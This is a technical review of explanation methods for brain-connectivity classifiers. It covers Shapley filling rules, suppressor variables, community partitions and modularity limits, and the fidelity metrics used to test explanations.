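Janzing and colleagues apply this argument to SHAP, a widely used program for estimating Shapley values. SHAP's definition used conditional filling, but its algorithm used marginal filling as an approximation, the same mismatch as in Li and colleagues' autism study. Janzing and colleagues think the algorithm was right and the definition wrong, and they warn against "improving" the program by changing the algorithm to match the definition.

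They also compared the two fillings on linear models, including models of smartphone motion data, and found smaller errors with marginal filling. But they had defined the correct score as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, which is the marginal score of a linear model, so the experiment couldn't have favoured conditional filling. It does show how much the scores from the two fillings can differ.

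Kumar and colleagues see problems with both conditional and marginal filling. They accept that conditional scores can reveal that a model depends on a proxy for a feature it never received. A lender's model might leave out race, for example, while including a neighbourhood that predicts it. However, conditional filling requires the distribution of the missing features for every possible set of known ones. Estimating it takes a second model, of the data, whose errors affect the explanation. Marginal filling avoids this, but they object that its scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs it has learned nothing about. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

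Conditional filling would be difficult for brain graphs because it involves so many correlations. A graph of 116 regions has 6,670 possible edges, which gives about 22 million correlations between pairs of edges. Madani and colleagues had only 400 scans, so any estimate of these correlations would rely heavily on simplifying assumptions, which would then influence the scores.

Chen and colleagues found that choosing a different model can make conditional filling unnecessary. In a gene experiment, they trained an elastic net, a linear model with a penalty that encourages correlated features to share the weight. Marginal scores for this model recovered more of the true genes than marginal scores for a sparser one, and did about as well as conditional filling. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional estimates. This option is appealing for biomarker research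 because the shared credit describes something the model actually does. They tested it only on linear models.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third rule, which sets the known features by intervention and lets the others respond according to their causal relations. Suppose activity in B drives activity in A. Setting B to 1 then raises the expected value of A, so B gets r/2, as under conditional filling. If A drives B, or a third region drives both, setting B has no effect on A, so B gets 0. We can't tell from functional connectivity which case holds, because a correlation has no direction.

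Janzing and colleagues have the better argument about what a trained model uses. A score of 0.4 for B would be false for a model that ignores B. Conditional filling can't distinguish the three formulas in the table, and the objection about impossible inputs doesn't change that. The objection does limit what a marginal score means, since part of the score may reflect accidents of training that never affect a real prediction. Readers need to know which rule researchers chose, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper with Shapley scores name the value function behind them.

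### Regions that help a model without predicting the condition

A model can also depend heavily on a suppressor, which carries no information about the condition. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers the signal exactly, so the model's weights are 1 and −1, even though x₂ contains only the disturbance. In a brain scan, d might be an effect of breathing on two regions, only one of which differs between patients and controls.

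In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease may be related to blood pressure and not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out a more general version with two features:

x₁ = y + η₁ and x₂ = η₂.

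The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The noise terms η₁ and η₂ have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. Since x₂ has the same distribution in both classes, it predicts nothing by itself. But it does help to estimate the noise in x₁, whose expected value given x₂ is (c·s₁/s₂) · x₂. Subtracting that estimate gives

x₁ − (c·s₁/s₂) · x₂ = y + remaining noise,

where the variance of the remaining noise is s₁²(1 − c²). No other rule classifies better, so the best weights are proportional to (1, −c·s₁/s₂).

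With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, the ratio s₁/s₂ is 1.265, and the weights are proportional to (1, −1.012). Scaled to unit length, they are 0.703 and −0.711. The weight on x₂ is larger in magnitude even though x₂ has no connection to the label, and adding x₂ to a classifier that uses only x₁ would raise its accuracy from 87% to 97%.

### How explainers score the suppressor

Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for what various explainers would output for this model. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the numbers above. The two Shapley rows use the input x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

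| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Model weight, or gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Deletion (rise in squared error) | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Shuffling the feature's values (rise in squared error) | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Shapley value, marginal filling | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Shapley value, conditional filling | 0.82 | −0.13 |

Several other explainers also give the suppressor importance. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, so it approximately reproduces the weights of a linear classifier. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as marginal filling. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that reverses the prediction, which here means lowering x₁ and raising x₂ by about 0.49 each.

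Conditional filling reduces the suppressor's score for this input without removing it. If x₂ had its average value of 0, its conditional score would be 0.23. A high x₁ with no sign of noise in x₂ is stronger evidence for the positive class than a high x₁ alone, so x₂ gets some of the credit. Conditional scores are therefore not simply "true to the data", the phrase Chen and colleagues use for them. Their gene experiment could not have shown this, because the simulated drug response was a plain sum of 40 genes plus noise, and the best linear model would use those 40 genes and no suppressors.

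A few methods give x₂ a score of exactly zero. One is FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure), which scores a feature by how much the model's average output changes across people with different values of that feature. When x₂ is higher by 1, x₁ is on average higher by 1.012, and the effects of these two increases on the output cancel out.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested explanation methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that determined the class appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the disturbance from the upper left. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly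 accurate when the signal was strongest.

They then measured how well each explainer ranked the signal pixels above the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP, which they ran with an option that accounts for correlations, did moderately well. FIRM and three methods based on activation patterns came close to 1 when the signal was strongest. Some explainers gave the upper right corner, which contained only the disturbance, more importance than the lower left corner, which contained only signal.

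These numbers measure how well an explanation finds pixels related to the class, not how faithful it is to the classifier. The benchmark counts any importance in the upper right corner as a mistake, even though using that corner could help the classifiers.

### From weights to activation patterns

The activation pattern is a correction that Haufe and others proposed for linear models in 2014. It replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output:

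a = Cov(x, f(x)) = Σₓ · w,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and w is the list of weights. A weight describes how to extract the signal from the features, while an activation pattern describes how the extracted signal appears in them.

In the two-feature example, x₁ has a variance of 1.8 (0.8 from the noise and 1 from the label), x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The pattern is therefore

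a₁ = 1.8 · 0.703 + 0.506 · (−0.711) = 0.91,

a₂ = 0.506 · 0.703 + 0.5 · (−0.711) = 0.

(The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for a₁ gives a smaller number because it leaves out the variance due to the label. The zero for x₂ is the same either way.)

The score of zero correctly reflects that x₂ is unrelated to the label, but it doesn't show that the model uses x₂. Without x₂, accuracy would fall from 97% to 87%.

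Activation patterns can even rank two models in the wrong order by how much they rely on a feature. A simpler classifier that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂ leaves the noise in its output. Because x₂ correlates with that noise, its covariance with the output is 0.51. The activation pattern therefore gives x₂ a score of 0.51 for a model that ignores it and 0 for a model that gives it the largest weight. A suppressor gets a score of zero only if the model has removed the noise properly. Researchers could instead use the covariance with the true label, which is zero in both cases, but that covariance does not depend on the model.

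### Is credit for a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues consider it a mistake for most purposes explanations are supposed to serve. They use the term "statistical association property" for the earlier requirement that a high score must imply an association with the label. No method in the table of scores above has this property.

Haufe and colleagues base their case on how people use explanations. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature unrelated to the disease may reject a good model, and a scientist may waste time investigating the feature. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex, an auditor may conclude that the model discriminates, when it could be subtracting the effect of that attribute from another feature. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about image classifiers. A watermark can score highly because the model uses it as a shortcut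 to the label or because it acts as a suppressor, and the scores alone do not distinguish the two. Haufe and colleagues add that deletion tests don't help, because removing a suppressor also makes the model worse.

They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. In one of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂, and the model adds x₁ and x₂ to recover y. Its output is statistically independent of x₂, and they say that intervening on x₂ would not affect it. That is true of an intervention in the world, where raising x₂ by 1 would also lower x₁ by 1. But raising x₂ by 1 only in the model's input, with x₁ unchanged, raises the output by 1. Both statements can be true because, as Janzing and colleagues point out, real features are distinct from an algorithm's inputs. Reliance concerns the inputs, and in that sense the model does use x₂.

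This matters in practice because the noise may change. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner on which the noise in the two features is no longer correlated, and nothing else changes. The two-feature classifier would still subtract x₂, which would now add noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy would fall from 97% to 81%. A classifier that ignored x₂ would stay at 87%. A developer who saw an importance of zero for x₂ would have no reason to check for this problem.

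Haufe and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs may need this, and that different purposes call for different definitions of correctness. The two sides therefore disagree less than the criticism first suggests. The association property is a sensible requirement for claims about autism, for example, but the wrong one for claims about an autism classifier. Researchers can report both a region's effect on the output and its association with the diagnosis. A large effect with no association would suggest a suppressor, or a region that matters only in combination with others.

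Combinations are a problem for the association property even when the question is about the condition. If two independent features are each −1 or 1 and the label is their product, neither is associated with the label by itself, yet together they determine it. A method with the association property would have to call both unimportant. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use an example of this kind to argue that testing one feature at a time is not enough. (They print it with features of 0 and 1, for which each feature is informative alone, but it works with −1 and 1.)

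### Attempts to remove the effect

Martin and Haufe try to keep the combinations and lose the suppressors by using causal knowledge. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Glucose depends on both carbohydrates and diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 · carbohydrates + 40 · diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and affects 15% of patients, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 130, these assumptions give a 97% probability of diabetes if the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrates, and less than 0.1% if the patient ate 100 grams. Carbohydrates therefore get a negative Shapley value, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. In fact the breakfast only offers another explanation for the high reading.

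The cc-Shapley method calculates a feature's importance by setting the other features through intervention instead of observing them. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer contains information about breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what the patient ate doesn't change the estimate. Carbohydrates then score zero, while glucose keeps its positive score.

The cc-Shapley method needs a diagram of what causes what. This is easy to draw for glucose and breakfast, but nobody has a complete and reliable one for 116 brain regions. The scores also describe the expected label given the features, not the output of a particular trained model. Even with the right diagram, cc-Shapley would therefore show a neuroscientist how the regions relate to the label, but it wouldn't show a developer which regions the model uses.

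Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried to remove the correlations before training by whitening, which transforms the features into new ones that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The team tested five whitening transformations with 16 explainers on artificial images, some with linear and some with nonlinear patterns. Three of the transformations raised average explanation quality almost to the level found for images with uncorrelated backgrounds. The other two helped less, and the benefit varied a good deal between explainers.

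The two-feature example shows why whitening may only partly work. One of the three best transformations, which Clark and colleagues call sphering, makes the second new feature −0.32x₁ + 1.64x₂. The best classifier gives this feature 39% of the weight of the first, compared with 101% for the suppressor before whitening. The new feature is associated with the label because it contains some of x₁, but a heat map would still display its score at the position of x₂. Whitening also requires training a different model on different inputs, so it can't explain an existing classifier.

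### What happens when correlated regions share a score

Sub-network explanations offer a simpler way to handle redundancy. If A and B from the first example belong to one community, that community scores 1 under both fillings, however strongly A and B are correlated, and there is no need to divide the credit between them. Chen and colleagues observe that the two fillings agree whenever the parts an explainer alters are independent, and they suggest looking for independent parts. A partition that put all the correlation inside communities would produce them.

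Grouping also makes marginal filling more realistic. When an explainer replaces a whole community with values from one other person's scan, those values are consistent with one another, and only the combinations between communities may be unrealistic.

But brain communities are correlated, and grouping regions can strengthen those correlations. Suppose two communities have ten regions each, with a correlation of 0.5 between regions in the same community and 0.3 between regions in different ones. Averaging cancels much of the variation specific to each region and keeps the shared variation, so the two community averages have a correlation of 0.55. If a model used only the first average, and both averages were one standard deviation above their means, conditional filling would give 27% of the credit to the second, unused community. For two single regions with a correlation of 0.3, the unused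 region would get 15%.

Redundancy can also change the score of a region that isn't redundant. Suppose the model needs both A and the information in B, so that each gets ½. Kumar and colleagues consider adding a third feature, C, that is an exact copy of B. By their formulas, A's score then rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. If either A or the information in B were enough on its own, adding the copy would instead lower A's score from ½ to ⅓. Treating B and C as one player restores the original scores. The case for merging exact copies is clear, but real regions only partly repeat each other, and Kumar and colleagues see no obvious rule for when to count two related features as one.

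Scoring communities instead of single regions doesn't solve the problem of suppressors either. If x₁ and x₂ share a community, its score at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 is 0.69, the model's full output. The model does rely on this community, and the community is associated with the label, but it would be wrong to conclude that both regions differ between patients and controls, because x₂ does not. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the two contributions nearly cancel and the community scores −0.01, although the model gives both regions large weights.

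If the two features are in different communities, the suppressor's community gets a score. The calculation is the same as for single regions, with community averages in place of x₁ and x₂. A community that mostly reflects breathing or head movement could therefore score highly in an autism classifier even if it did not differ between autistic and non-autistic people. Comparing the two groups' scans directly would reveal the lack of difference.

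## Does the result change when the graph is cut differently?

Grouping correlated regions into one community avoids dividing credit between them, but someone has to choose the communities. A different choice can change the scores even when the model, the scan and the filling rule stay the same.

### One model, several cuts

Suppose a model multiplies the activities of three regions, f = x₁ · x₂ · x₃. All three activities equal 1 in the scan, and the explainer sets the activity of any missing region to 0. The output is 1 if every region is present and 0 otherwise, so each region has a Shapley value of 1/3.

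If we treat regions 1 and 2 as one player and region 3 as another, neither player achieves anything without the other, so each gets 1/2. Region 3 had the same score as region 1 before this grouping, and now it gets half the credit. If we group regions 2 and 3 instead, region 1 gets half.

When communities are run in isolation, the explanation can omit a region that the model uses. Let f = x₁ · x₂ + x₃, with a full output of 2. If the communities are {1, 2} and {3}, each gives 1 when run alone. If they are {1} and {2, 3}, the outputs are 0 and 1. GECo would then return only {2, 3}, because only its output exceeds the mean of 0.5, even though removing region 1 from the full scan halves the output.

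### The Owen value

The Owen value, the variant of the Shapley value that also scores the regions inside each community, first divides the output among the communities by Shapley's rule and then divides each community's share among its members. For region i it is

Σ over H and C of [ |H|! · (m − |H| − 1)! / m! ] · [ |C|! · (q − |C| − 1)! / q! ] · [ v(H ∪ C ∪ {i}) − v(H ∪ C) ],

where m is the number of communities and q is the number of regions in i's own community. H is any set of other communities, each present in full, and C is any set of the other regions in i's community.

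In the first example, with communities {1, 2} and {3}, region 1 adds something only when regions 2 and 3 are both present. Both factors in front are then 1/2, so region 1's score is 1/4.

| Communities | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The Shapley value measures what a region adds across all combinations of the other regions. The Owen value measures what it adds when every other community is either completely present or completely absent. The Owen value suits someone who has independent reasons to think the communities act as units and wants to know which regions account for a community's share. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (Tarkowski, Michalak and colleagues, 2018) lists the properties that define the Owen value. One of them explains the table,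 because it gives equal totals to communities that contribute equally, whatever their sizes.

The same property helps with duplicated regions. In the earlier example of a model that needs both A and the information in B, adding an exact copy of B raised A's Shapley value from 1/2 to 2/3. If B and its copy are in the same community, A's value stays at 1/2, and B and its copy each get 1/4.

The Owen value also needs fewer model runs than the Shapley value. With 116 regions in ten communities of 11 or 12, it involves at most about 17 million coalitions, compared with 2¹¹⁶. It takes other communities into account, unlike H-SVE, which treats them as unknown and so misses the XOR model.

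The partition affects Owen values only if three or more regions interact. When a model multiplies two regions, each gets half of the product's value whether or not they share a community. The Owen values for x₁ · x₂ + x₃ are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 1 under every partition, including the one that made region 1 disappear under isolation. Some of the sensitivity to the partition comes from testing communities in isolation, and an explainer can avoid it by also testing them in combination. The rest comes from interactions among three or more regions, which are likely in a neural network with several layers.

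### What fixes the cut in practice

In brain studies, the cut depends on at least five choices, and some of them also change the model.

| Choice | Does changing it require a new model? |
|---|---|
| Atlas | Yes |
| Edge threshold | Yes, if the classifier receives the thresholded graph |
| Communities from a group average or from each person's graph | No |
| Community-detection algorithm | No |
| Number of communities | No |

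(The last three answers assume that the communities serve only the explanation. Bannadabhavi and colleagues built theirs into the classifier, so they would have to retrain it.)

Atlases divide the brain on different principles. The 116-region atlas that Madani and colleagues used is based on anatomical landmarks, and another with 68 regions is based on the folds of the cortex, according to *Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a review of dementia research. *A Brain Graph Foundation Model* (2025) also uses functional atlases, with up to 333 regions. One of them, Power264, consists of spheres centred on functional hubs, so any region that an explainer highlights in it was already chosen as a hub.

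An atlas region can also combine areas that behave differently. If a condition strengthens the connections of one half of a region and weakens those of the other half by the same amount, the region's average may not change. *Supervised brain node and network construction under voxel-level functional imaging* (2024) examines one region of a 268-region atlas, which contains 364 voxels and therefore 66,066 voxel pairs. Connectivity correlated negatively with a cognition score for 44% of the pairs and positively for 56%, with correlations no stronger than 0.12. Noise would also produce a nearly even split, so the signs alone are weak evidence of opposing effects. But if the effects are real, a classifier that receives one average signal for the region can't use them, and no explainer could reveal them.

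However, *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification* warns that atlases with very small regions can add noise and false connections.

Edge thresholds may discard useful information too. Li, Duda and colleagues (2023) tested this on two classification tasks in *Interpretable Sparsification of Brain Graphs*. Removing weak edges lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 52.0% and from 55.4% to 54.8%. They interpret this as a loss of important edges, but the standard deviations were between 3 and 6 points, so the drops could easily be chance. A threshold can also alter the communities while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, because modularity is extremely sensitive to even individual connections, according to *Community detection in graphs* (2009).

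Finding communities separately in each person's graph, as GECo does, can create differences between people's explanations that don't come from the model. Suppose the model computes x₁ · x₂ + x₃ for everyone. If one person's graph splits into {1, 2} and {3} and another's into {1} and {2, 3}, isolation credits region 1 in the first person but not in the second. If the second split is more common among autistic people, region 1 will seem to matter less for classifying them. A partition of the group's average graph avoids this, but it may fit some individuals badly.

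Explainers that learn edge masks involve a similar choice, between one mask for all graphs and a separate mask for each. Li, Duda and colleagues found that a shared mask learned while training the model led to better classification than separate masks learned afterwards. They argue that separate masks are more vulnerable to noise. However, they measured how well a model performs on the edges that remain after masking, and a mask learned during training also shapes the model. Their result therefore doesn't show that a shared mask would explain an existing classifier better.

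### Modularity and its resolution limit

GECo and the autism study by Li, Dvornek and colleagues both find communities by looking for high modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the modularity of a partition as

Q = Σ over communities s of [ l_s / L − (d_s / 2L)² ].

Here L is the number of edges in the whole graph, l_s is the number inside community s, and d_s is the sum of the degrees of the community's nodes. The first term is the share of all edges that fall inside the community. The second is the share expected if the edges were placed at random while every node kept its degree. A high Q means the communities contain many more edges than expected by chance.

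Because L appears in the formula, the best way to divide one part of a graph depends on the size of the rest. Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with a ring of 30 groups. Each group has five nodes, all connected to one another, and a single edge joins it to the next group. The graph has 330 edges. The obvious partition treats each group as a community, which contributes 10/330 − (22/660)² = 0.0292, for a total modularity of 0.876. Merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises the total to 0.888. An algorithm that maximised modularity would therefore fail to find the 30 groups.

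"Resolution limit in community detection" calculates that, even when only one edge connects two communities, modularity can fail to separate them if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, where L is the total number of edges in the graph. If the communities share many edges, the limit can reach L/4.

Madani and colleagues' graph, with about 1,334 edges, would have limits of about 26 and 333. A group of seven fully connected regions has 21 edges, which is below the lower limit, and a group of 26 has 325, which is below the upper one. The upper limit is a worst case, but it may be more realistic for brain graphs, because their communities usually share many edges.

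Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, give a simpler rule: merging communities i and j raises modularity whenever the number of edges between them exceeds dᵢ · dⱼ / 2L. If the 1,334 edges are spread evenly over ten communities, this cutoff is 26.7. Merging two communities then raises modularity if 27 edges connect them but not if 26 do, so a single correlation just above the threshold for drawing an edge can decide whether they merge. After a merger, an explainer that scores whole communities can no longer show that the model uses only one of the two.

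Some algorithms have a setting that favours smaller or larger communities. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that adjusting this setting doesn't solve the problem in general. At low settings the method merges small communities, and at high settings it splits large ones. If a graph contains communities of very different sizes, no setting may avoid both errors, even when other methods find the communities easily. Good and colleagues point out that some weighted graphs can escape the resolution limit, if the total weight between communities stays close to what chance predicts.

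### Many partitions with almost the same score

Even without a resolution limit, the best partition often has only slightly higher modularity than the alternatives. Good and colleagues show that in a graph of k equally sized communities, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², or 0.02 for ten communities. In the brain example, if 20 edges connect the two communities and 26.7 are expected, merging them lowers Q by only 0.005.

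Ten communities form 45 possible pairs to merge, and there are many more ways to merge several at once. Good and colleagues estimate that a graph with k communities has at least 2^(k−1) competing partitions. For ten communities, that is at least 512, and up to 115,975 if every community has edges to every other. These counts include some poor partitions, such as the one that puts the whole graph into a single community and has a modularity of zero. But Good and colleagues expect dense graphs to be closer to the higher figure, and most weighted graphs to have more near-ties in modularity than unweighted ones.

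They also examined how much the high-scoring partitions of a real network differ, sampling about 1,200 partitions of a 482-node network of chemical reactions in the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*. The partitions disagreed mainly about the largest communities, which researchers are most likely to name and interpret. Merging all but the nine largest communities into one group reduced the average distance between partitions by only 0.05%, compared with 13% for a random graph with the same degrees. The reduction would have been much larger if the partitions had disagreed mainly about small communities.

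Good and colleagues didn't study brain graphs, but they expect the problem in any network with modular or hierarchical structure. It is easy to overlook because a greedy algorithm like GECo's makes the same merges each time it runs on the same graph, apart from ties, so it returns one partition without indicating that others exist.

### Tests of different partitions

Amato and colleagues found that using other community-detection algorithms made little difference to GECo, which is the most direct evidence that the cut may not matter much. But their graphs were probably an easy case. The synthetic ones were random graphs of 25 nodes with a small pattern attached, and such patterns suit a method based on communities. The real ones were molecules with averages of 21 to 29 atoms. None of the graphs had weighted edges.

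The resolution limit is also much less of a problem in graphs this small. A molecule with 22 bonds has limits of about 3.3 and 5.5 edges, and a benzene ring, which determines the label in one of their datasets, has six edges. We can therefore infer little from their result about a graph with 1,334 edges. Amato and colleagues hope that better community detection will improve the "resolution and granularity" of GECo's explanations, which suggests that they expect the partition to matter in some cases.

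Image explainers have a similar problem when they cut a picture into blocks. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) presents h-Shap, which divides an image into four quadrants and computes their Shapley values in 16 runs of the model. It discards quadrants whose value is zero or below a chosen tolerance, then divides the rest the same way until they reach a minimum size. If only one pixel of a 1,024 × 1,024 image matters, h-Shap can find it in at most 160 runs.

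Teneggi and colleagues prove that the scores are exact under the assumption that an image is positive if at least one part of it is positive by itself. This assumption suits tasks such as finding an infected cell, but an object that lies across a cut can violate it. Suppose the model responds only when both halves of a cell are visible, and the halves are in different quadrants. Those two quadrants each score 1/2, so h-Shap goes on to divide each of them. While it divides one quadrant, it hides the rest of the image, so the two halves are never visible together and every smaller block scores zero.

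Discarding low-scoring blocks is also risky because a block can score low when large contributions inside it nearly cancel. The community in the earlier suppressor example scored −0.01 for this reason, and a search of this kind would have discarded it without examining the two regions inside. Teneggi and colleagues chose equal quadrants for simplicity and note that cuts could follow the data instead. Such cuts might keep more objects whole, but the explanation would then depend on how someone chose them.

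### Tests of different atlases

Comparing atlases is harder because each atlas needs its own model. When Madani and colleagues moved from 116 regions to 39, the reported accuracy rose from 73.3% to 84.0%. They say the atlas alone can't explain the gain, because the new model also had three layers instead of two and used batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers. They also point out that 84.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers among 60 people. They gave importance scores only for the 116-region model, so we can't tell whether the posterior cingulate and the precuneus would still rank first with the 39-region atlas.

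Similar accuracy across atlases wouldn't settle that question either, because two equally accurate models can rely on different regions. *Benchmarking machine learning models in lesion-symptom mapping for predicting language outcomes* compared four atlases for predicting language abilities after a stroke and found that the choice of atlas had no significant effect on accuracy. For autism, *A short investigation of the effect of the selection of human brain* suggests that the best atlas may differ between the sites that contributed scans to ABIDE.

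A few studies compare the important regions themselves. *Integrated Brain Connectivity Analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI* (2024) uses a GNN to predict cognitive ability from three kinds of brain scan. It repeats the analysis with a 200-region atlas and reports the same top features, with minor discrepancies. Regions in different atlases don't match exactly, so "the same" presumably means the same approximate locations or functional networks.

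*Identifying Influential nodes in Brain Networks via Self-Supervised Graph-Transformer* (2024) measures the overlap on the surface of the brain. It selects the top 20% of regions in each of two atlases and divides the area they share by the area of the second selection. Most of the selected area was in both, although the first atlas produced a wider spread of important regions in the frontal lobe. This measure can overstate the agreement when the first selection is larger. If the first covers 40% of the cortex and the second covers 10% and lies entirely inside the first, the overlap is 100%, but the two selections share only a quarter of their combined area.

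Both results suggest that the most important regions often stay in roughly the same place when the atlas changes, but the reason is less clear. The second model was self-supervised, meaning it learned from the scans without labels such as a diagnosis. The study suggests that the high overlap for resting-state scans may reflect stable characteristics of the signal itself. If so, the agreement would be evidence of prominence but would not show what a classifier uses.

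### Total or average?

Researchers who choose communities of different sizes also have to decide whether to sum or average the region scores in each one. Tarkowski and colleagues describe a similar choice for networks in general, between ranking nodes by the most valuable group and ranking them by the group with the highest average value per node.

Suppose region scores are random and independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no community is special.

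| Community | Typical total | Typical average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 regions | 4 ± 2 | 1 ± 0.5 |
| 36 regions | 36 ± 6 | 1 ± 0.17 |

Ranking by total almost always puts the large community first. Ranking by average favors neither community in the long run, but the small community's average varies three times as much. Small communities therefore tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of a ranking by chance. An average of 1.5 would be one standard deviation above expectation for the small community and three for the large one.

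It is fairer to compare each community's average to the averages of many random sets with the same number of regions. Even this can exaggerate how unusual a community is, because regions in the same community often have more similar scores than scattered regions do.

Dividing a deletion score by the number of regions is harder to justify. If two regions duplicate each other, deleting both may reduce the output from 1 to 0 while deleting only one leaves it unchanged, so the average of 0.5 per region matches neither effect.

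### Comparing several cuts

Researchers can check how much depends on the cut by keeping the model fixed and repeating the explanation with several reasonable partitions. These could come from different algorithms, different numbers of communities, and, for algorithms with a random element, different starting points. Since communities change from one partition to the next, it is easier to compare the scores of single regions, either their Owen values or the score of whichever community contains them. For x₁ · x₂ + x₃, isolation gives each region's community these scores:

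| Communities | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Region 3 scores 1 every time because it works alone. The scores for regions 1 and 2 range from 0 to 1, depending on which other regions they appear with. No single row would show this. A paper could report each region's range, or how often it appears in the explanation, in little space.

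Random partitions with the same community sizes are a useful control. If random groups score as highly as the detected communities, those communities have no special importance for the model, even if some of them score well.

For atlases and thresholds, researchers also need to train several models with each setting. Two models trained on the same atlas may rely on different regions because they started from different weights. Researchers can attribute a difference between atlases to the atlas only if it is larger than the differences between models trained on the same atlas.

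A wide range doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The Owen values for x₁ · x₂ · x₃ vary between 1/4 and 1/2, and each is correct for its partition. Scores can also stay the same without being faithful to the model, because an explainer that only counted each region's edges would give the same scores under every partition of a graph into communities, whatever model it was applied to.

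## Is deleting or isolating a sub-network a fair test?

Scores that stay the same under every partition can still be wrong about the model. To check them, researchers usually alter the input and watch the output. An explanation is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when they keep only the part of the input it identifies, and necessary if the prediction changes when they remove that part.

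Two scores measure this. For an explanation S of a graph G,

Fid+ = f(G) − f(G without S),

Fid− = f(G) − f(S),

where f is the model's probability for the class it predicted from the whole graph. Researchers average both over many graphs. A good explanation has a high Fid+ and a low Fid−.

Fid+ is the deletion score from earlier, and Fid− is the full output minus the isolation score. An explainer therefore has an advantage when it is tested on the quantity it was designed to optimise. In *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022), the version of an explainer designed for necessity got the higher Fid+, and the version designed for sufficiency got the lower Fid−.

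For the earlier invented classifier with communities A, B and C, whose full output is 1.0, the scores are:

| Explanation | Output without it | Fid+ | Output from it alone | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

B and C are the best pair by Fid−, while A and B are the best by Fid+. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two measures in the characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−. The score is 0.57 for B and C and 0.75 for A and B.

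Some researchers count changes in the predicted class instead of changes in probability. If the model predicts the class whenever its output exceeds 0.5, A and B together get a perfect score, with a Fid+ of 1 and a Fid− of 0. B and C get 0 on both measures, as do A and C.

Definitions also vary between papers. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) measures whether the model gives the true label, not whether it repeats its own prediction. Suppose a model misdiagnoses someone, an explainer correctly finds the region responsible, and removing that region corrects the diagnosis. The explanation then gets a Fid+ of −1 even though it is correct. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes Fid+ first as the effect of removing the explanation and then as how well the explanation preserves the prediction, which are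 opposite tests.

### Larger explanations score better

The last row of the table shows a basic problem with both scores. The whole graph is always sufficient, and removing it leaves nothing to base a prediction on, so it gets perfect scores without explaining anything. Size also helps explanations that cover only part of the graph. When *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) increased the explanation size from 1 to 10 edges, necessity rose. Necessity was lower on datasets with larger graphs, so scores from different datasets aren't comparable. Ten edges are almost half of a molecule with 22 bonds, but less than 1% of a brain graph with 1,334 edges.

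Researchers should therefore compare explanations of the same size. For brain communities, matching the number of regions may not be enough. Deleting a community of hubs removes more edges than deleting a community of poorly connected regions, and this alone could change the output more. A better control is a random set of regions with the same number of regions and edges as the community.

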